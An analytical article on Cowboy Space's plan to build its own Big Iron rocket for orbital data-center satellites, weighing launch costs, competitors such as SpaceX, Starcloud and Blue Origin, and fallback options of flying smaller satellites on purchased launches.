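SpaceX has often launched satellites for its competitors. OneWeb, an internet satellite company that competes with SpaceX's Starlink network, lost access to Russian rockets in March 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. It turned to SpaceX, which first launched OneWeb satellites on a Falcon 9 that December. Amazon, whose Leo network also competes with Starlink, has contracted 13 launches with SpaceX, according to Analysys Mason (2026). AST relies on Falcon 9 too.

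Those customers benefited from a rocket that flew often and had room to spare. Starship may have less spare capacity at first, because it has to launch Starlink satellites and SpaceX's Starmind orbital data centers and support NASA's Artemis Moon missions. Foust reports a growing belief in the industry that SpaceX will use Starship mainly for itself. Fernholz also warns in *Space data centers face rocket shortage* that the big new rockets may be unavailable to outside customers for years because their owners have other priorities.

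SpaceX's price may be a bigger obstacle than a refusal to sell launches, because SpaceX would want the same flights for its own orbital data centers. At the prices ground data centers charge, a one-megawatt satellite earns about $10 million a year. If investors require a 15% return, five years of those earnings justify spending about $33.5 million up front. The chips and other satellite equipment cost about $29.2 million even with mass production, which leaves roughly $4 million for launch. SpaceX could make that $4 million by launching its own satellite instead, so it has little reason to charge less. Cowboy Space could not afford much more unless its satellites cost less or its customers paid more.

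A launch company also learns a lot about its customers, including how heavy their satellites are and when they will be ready. The satellite operator Globalstar raised a similar concern when it asked the FCC to examine a supplier conflict in Rocket Lab's $8 billion deal for Iridium, a competitor, according to SatNews.

Starlink shows the value of owning a working rocket, because SpaceX can launch its satellites at cost and choose when they fly. But Falcon 9 had been flying for nine years, mostly for paying customers, when it launched the first large batch of Starlink satellites in May 2019. SpaceX could therefore develop the satellites without having to prove the rocket at the same time. Cowboy Space wants to test its rocket and its satellites on the same flight.

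A company that buys launches can still be delayed by new rockets, as Amazon was. In April 2022 it ordered up to 83 launches on Vulcan, Ariane 6 and New Glenn, three rockets that had not yet flown. All three were late, and in January 2026 Amazon asked the FCC for two more years to launch half of its constellation, blaming a shortage of rockets. While it waited, Amazon could launch satellites on Atlas V and Falcon 9, but a Stampede satellite could not switch rockets because it contains Big Iron's upper stage.

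### Lifting the same metal twice

Yaffe's argument about weight is correct for most rockets, because the upper stage becomes scrap and the satellite needs its own body and radiators. He told Woodburn that a company launching small GPU satellites is "paying for that same metal twice". In the May press release, quoted by Evertiq, Bhatt claimed more broadly that starting from "a blank sheet" lets the company design the whole vehicle around the data center's needs.

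But the saving looks small. The stage's skin would radiate only about a fifth of the heat, and the coolant tubes it needs would weigh about as much as the radiator panels it replaces. The main saving therefore comes from not needing a separate satellite body. If that body weighed 1.5 tons, omitting it would save about a tenth of a one-megawatt satellite's 15-ton mass.

However, the satellite has to carry the empty stage for its whole life. A stage of 5 to 10 tons adds 350 to 700 kg of disposal propellant, using the earlier figure of 7% of mass. The net saving is about one ton per satellite, plus whatever the company saves by sharing flight computers between the rocket and the satellite.

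Reusing an upper stage could save more money than using it as the satellite's body. Forethought estimates that a Starship upper stage costs $30 million to build. If SpaceX flies it ten times with six 15-ton satellites on each flight, the stage costs $0.5 million per satellite. Big Iron's stage would cost $3 million even with mass production. If we assume the satellite body it replaces is worth $1 million, the net cost is still $2 million.

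The comparison depends on SpaceX reusing the stage about that often, which it has not yet done. If each stage flew only once, it would cost $5 million per satellite, and Big Iron's approach would be cheaper.

### Time, money and a second way to fail

Buying launches looks safer than building a rocket. Both routes require a working satellite, so the comparison depends on the chance of being able to launch it. Cowboy Space is building its own rocket and has about an even chance of never launching it. A company that plans to buy suitable launches has roughly a 75% chance of being able to do so by the early 2030s, since several companies should be selling them by then, although the price might still be too high.

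Combining the rocket and the satellite also makes both harder to change. A heavier cooling system alters the rocket's balance and how it vibrates in flight, so engineers may have to repeat some of its tests. A fault in the upper-stage engine would halt satellite deliveries as well as launches. SpaceX had more freedom with Starlink. It roughly tripled the mass of each satellite between 2019 and 2023 and kept using Falcon 9 by putting fewer satellites on each flight.

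Forethought makes the strongest case against a new rocket on cost. It considers Starship the only rocket on track to make launches cheap and frequent enough for large orbital data centers, with competitors three to five years behind. Its estimates of SpaceX's own costs are much lower than Big Iron's are likely to be:

| How SpaceX uses Starship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram to low orbit | Cost per 15-ton satellite in a high polar orbit |
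|---|---|---|---|
| Booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | $41 million | $228 | $5.1 million |
| Both stages fly 10 times | $14 million | $93 | $2.3 million |
| Both stages fly 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 | $1.3 million |

The last column assumes that a high polar orbit cuts Starship's capacity by a third, so it could carry eight satellites in the first row and six in the others, if they fit. A Big Iron launch, including the upper stage, would cost an estimated $16.9 million if its costs were like Falcon's and $5.6 million with mass production. SpaceX could therefore match Big Iron's best case even if it threw away every Starship upper stage.

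But these figures are SpaceX's costs, and customers pay its prices. The next table shows how many launches Cowboy Space would need to recover an assumed $1 billion in rocket development costs, which is between the development costs of Falcon 9 and New Glenn. The saving on each launch is the price of a purchased launch plus $1 million for a separate satellite body, minus the cost of launching Big Iron. The table excludes interest on the $1 billion.

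| Price of launching one satellite on another rocket | Launches needed at Falcon-like costs | Launches needed with mass production |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million, about the advertised price of a Falcon 9 | 18 | 15 |
| $25 million, or about $1,670 per kg | 110 | 49 |
| $7.5 million, or $500 per kg | Never | 345 |
| $1.5 million, or $100 per kg | Never | Never |

Falcon-like costs are more realistic until at least 2040, because Cowboy Space will probably launch only 50 to 350 satellites by then. To recover the $1 billion, the rocket would have to replace purchased launches costing about $36 million each over 50 launches, or about $19 million each over 350. Even $19 million is well above the $8 to $12 million that the company can spend on each satellite for everything except its chips, so it would need customers willing to pay more than they would on the ground. Saving money is therefore a weak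 reason to build the rocket, and guaranteed access to orbit is a better one.

### How competitors plan to reach orbit

Most of the smaller companies planning orbital data centers intend to buy launches, while SpaceX and Blue Origin will use their own rockets.

| Company | Planned satellites | Rocket | Latest or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy Space | Up to 20,000 | Its own, Big Iron | First flight planned for late 2028 |
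| Starcloud | 88,000 | Plans to buy Starship launches | Hopes to fly Nvidia's space module in late 2028 |
| Orbital Compute | Up to 100,000 | Buying a place on Falcon 9 for its first test | One GPU in 2027, its first full satellite in 2028 |
| Google | Tests so far | In talks with SpaceX, according to press reports | Testing its AI chips in orbit |
| SpaceX | Up to 1 million | Its own, mainly Starship | Received FCC approval in November 2026 |
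| Blue Origin | Up to 51,600 | Its own, New Glenn | Return to flight expected in early 2027 |

Starcloud's plan depends on cheap Starship launches. Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* describes how Starcloud's founder, Philip Johnston, became convinced that data centers would be cheaper in orbit than on the ground after he saw SpaceX's manufacturing at Starbase in Texas. Starcloud has raised $250 million, but The Next Web reported in August that it could not yet book the rockets it wanted. If Starship stayed expensive, Starcloud would lose less than Cowboy Space because it isn't paying to develop a rocket, but it would have no other way to launch a large fleet.

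Orbital Compute is taking a smaller risk. It has raised only $5 million and will begin with a single GPU carried as part of another mission. If the chip fails or launches stay too expensive, its investors will lose little. Data Center Frontier also notes that losing one of Orbital Compute's 100-kilowatt satellites would remove a tenth as much computing capacity as losing a Stampede satellite. But $5 million would not pay for even one full satellite, so the low starting cost doesn't show that the company can complete its plan.

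Google announced its Suncatcher project in November 2025, with plans for satellites carrying its own AI chips in the same kind of dawn-dusk orbit as Stampede. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Google's parent, Alphabet, was discussing a launch deal with SpaceX, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026). Because SpaceX also runs an AI lab that competes with Google, a deal would be good evidence that SpaceX is willing to sell Starship launches to a direct competitor, though Google has much more bargaining power than a startup.

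Blue Origin shows the risk Cowboy Space would take by building its own rocket. Blue Origin already has a large rocket, New Glenn, but problems with it have kept the company from launching anything since May. Foust reports that the company aims to launch an upgraded New Glenn more than 100 times a year, but that the executive who described this goal in Paris gave no date for reaching it.

Cowboy Space still buys launches. Its first test satellite flew on a SpaceX rideshare mission, where many small satellites share a Falcon 9, and its second will need a launch in 2027. SpaceX is phasing out rideshare missions first.

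### What commentators think

Commentators mostly admire the plan's ambition but doubt that the company can carry it out. Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter Not Boring, first wondered "who would be dumb enough to compete with Elon in launch". He grew more interested when he learned that Bhatt's company had been working on energy in space before data centers became fashionable, and he called the plan bold. He was responding to the company's story and marketing more than assessing its engineering.

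Warfield wrote in SatNews in May that owning the rocket could give the company a lasting advantage. If it fails, he added, the $275 million will have bought "a very expensive proof that someone has to specialize." Since then, Falcon 9 launches have become much harder to buy, which strengthens his argument, but Starship has reached orbit and returned, which weakens it.

David Chernicoff of Data Center Frontier writes that building a rocket could give Cowboy Space control over its costs and schedule and let it launch less duplicated hardware. But it would also bring many more technical problems and a development bill that could reach billions of dollars. He considers Orbital Compute's satellites easier to test in stages. He also reports that insurers don't yet have enough data to price the risks of orbital data centers. That would matter if Cowboy Space tried to borrow money for its fleet,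 and a new rocket would add another risk for insurers to price.

The general business argument for combining launches with services is strongest for a company that already has a rocket. *RLV Markets VII* (2026), a post about reusable rockets on the blog Selenian Boondocks, argues that most of the economic value of space comes from what companies do after launch. A rocket company therefore has good reason to sell computing or internet service as well. Cowboy Space started with the service and is adding launch, which is the less valuable part of the business and the part with the worst record for startups.

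### Selling flights through Big Iron Express

Cowboy Space plans to offer Big Iron to other companies under the name Big Iron Express. Woodburn says customers could fly payloads that need up to a megawatt of power. The upper stage would presumably stay attached and supply electricity from its solar wings, so the customer would be renting a satellite as well as buying a launch.

Few customers need that much power. A large communications satellite uses about 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of what Big Iron would offer. Possible buyers include other data center companies, the military (for powerful radars), and space agencies (for testing large electric engines). A customer could also share the rocket stage with some of Cowboy Space's own chips and use only part of the power.

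Ordinary satellite launches would be a bigger market, especially after Falcon 9 retires. If Cowboy Space could charge $70 million for a launch that costs it $16.9 million, it would have $53 million per launch for development, factories and pads. At the same Falcon-like costs, a data center satellite would cost about $51 million, including its chips, and earn about $50 million over five years if it charged the same prices as data centers on the ground. The company could therefore make much more money in its first years by selling launches than by selling computing.

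That version of Big Iron would need a nose cone, a way to release the satellite and a way to dispose of the stage. It would also have to compete with Neutron, Terran R, Nova and Starship, which should push prices below $70 million by the time Big Iron flies. Unless Cowboy Space could build more rockets than it needed, each one it sold would leave one fewer for Stampede.

Big Iron Express is unlikely to bring in much money before the first flight. Yaffe told Woodburn that government customers "want to see a completed rocket". NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights to the Space Station in December 2008, 18 months before Falcon 9 first flew, but SpaceX had already reached orbit with Falcon 1. A similar contract would greatly improve Cowboy Space's chances, and successfully firing a complete engine might help it win one.

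### Flying smaller satellites on purchased rockets

A better fallback is to put one rack of GPUs on each satellite and buy launches. Each 72-GPU rack can run a very large AI model on its own, so customers would lose little if the company split the five racks among five satellites. The satellite is megawatt-sized mainly because the company chose to turn a whole rocket stage into one satellite.

A Cowboy Space satellite with one rack and 200 kilowatts of power would weigh 3 to 5.5 tons, based on dividing the earlier mass estimates by five and adding about 10% for a separate body. Orbital Compute's planned satellites would weigh about 4 tons with the same power. A medium rocket such as Neutron could probably carry one or two of Cowboy Space's smaller satellites, New Glenn perhaps five to ten, and Starship 18 to 33.

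A 100-megawatt fleet would then need 500 satellites and 15 to 28 Starship flights, compared with 100 Big Iron launches. The company could also start by launching one satellite on any available rocket. That would test the wings, radiators and chips together, probably years before Big Iron could, and a failure would destroy one rack instead of five.

One drawback is that the full 20 gigawatts would take 100,000 satellites, five times as many as the company has asked the FCC to approve, and all of them would have to avoid debris and one another. Another is that Starship will at first release satellites through a narrow slot, which suits SpaceX's flat designs, Foust reports. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, but it is unclear how available that will be. To fit the slot, Cowboy Space might have to take the racks apart and spread the chips across a flat body.

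Much of the company's work would still be useful, including its solar cell machines, lasers, cooling designs and new factory in Kent. *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the building has 291,035 square feet of space (about 27,000 square metres) and that the company will use it to produce its data center spacecraft. If production filled the whole floor, the factory could build about 330 full-size satellites a year, at the 500 square metres and 60 days per satellite assumed earlier. That is far more than Big Iron is likely to launch in any year before 2040.

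Cowboy Space could also keep developing the rocket while flying smaller satellites on other companies' launches. This would cost more at first, but the satellites could earn some revenue and show investors whether the computing business works. The company could then decide whether to continue with the rocket after the complete engine firing planned for summer 2027, before it commits to a launch pad and a rocket production line. If SpaceX or Blue Origin offers firm launch dates at an affordable price by then, the company should pause work on Big Iron.
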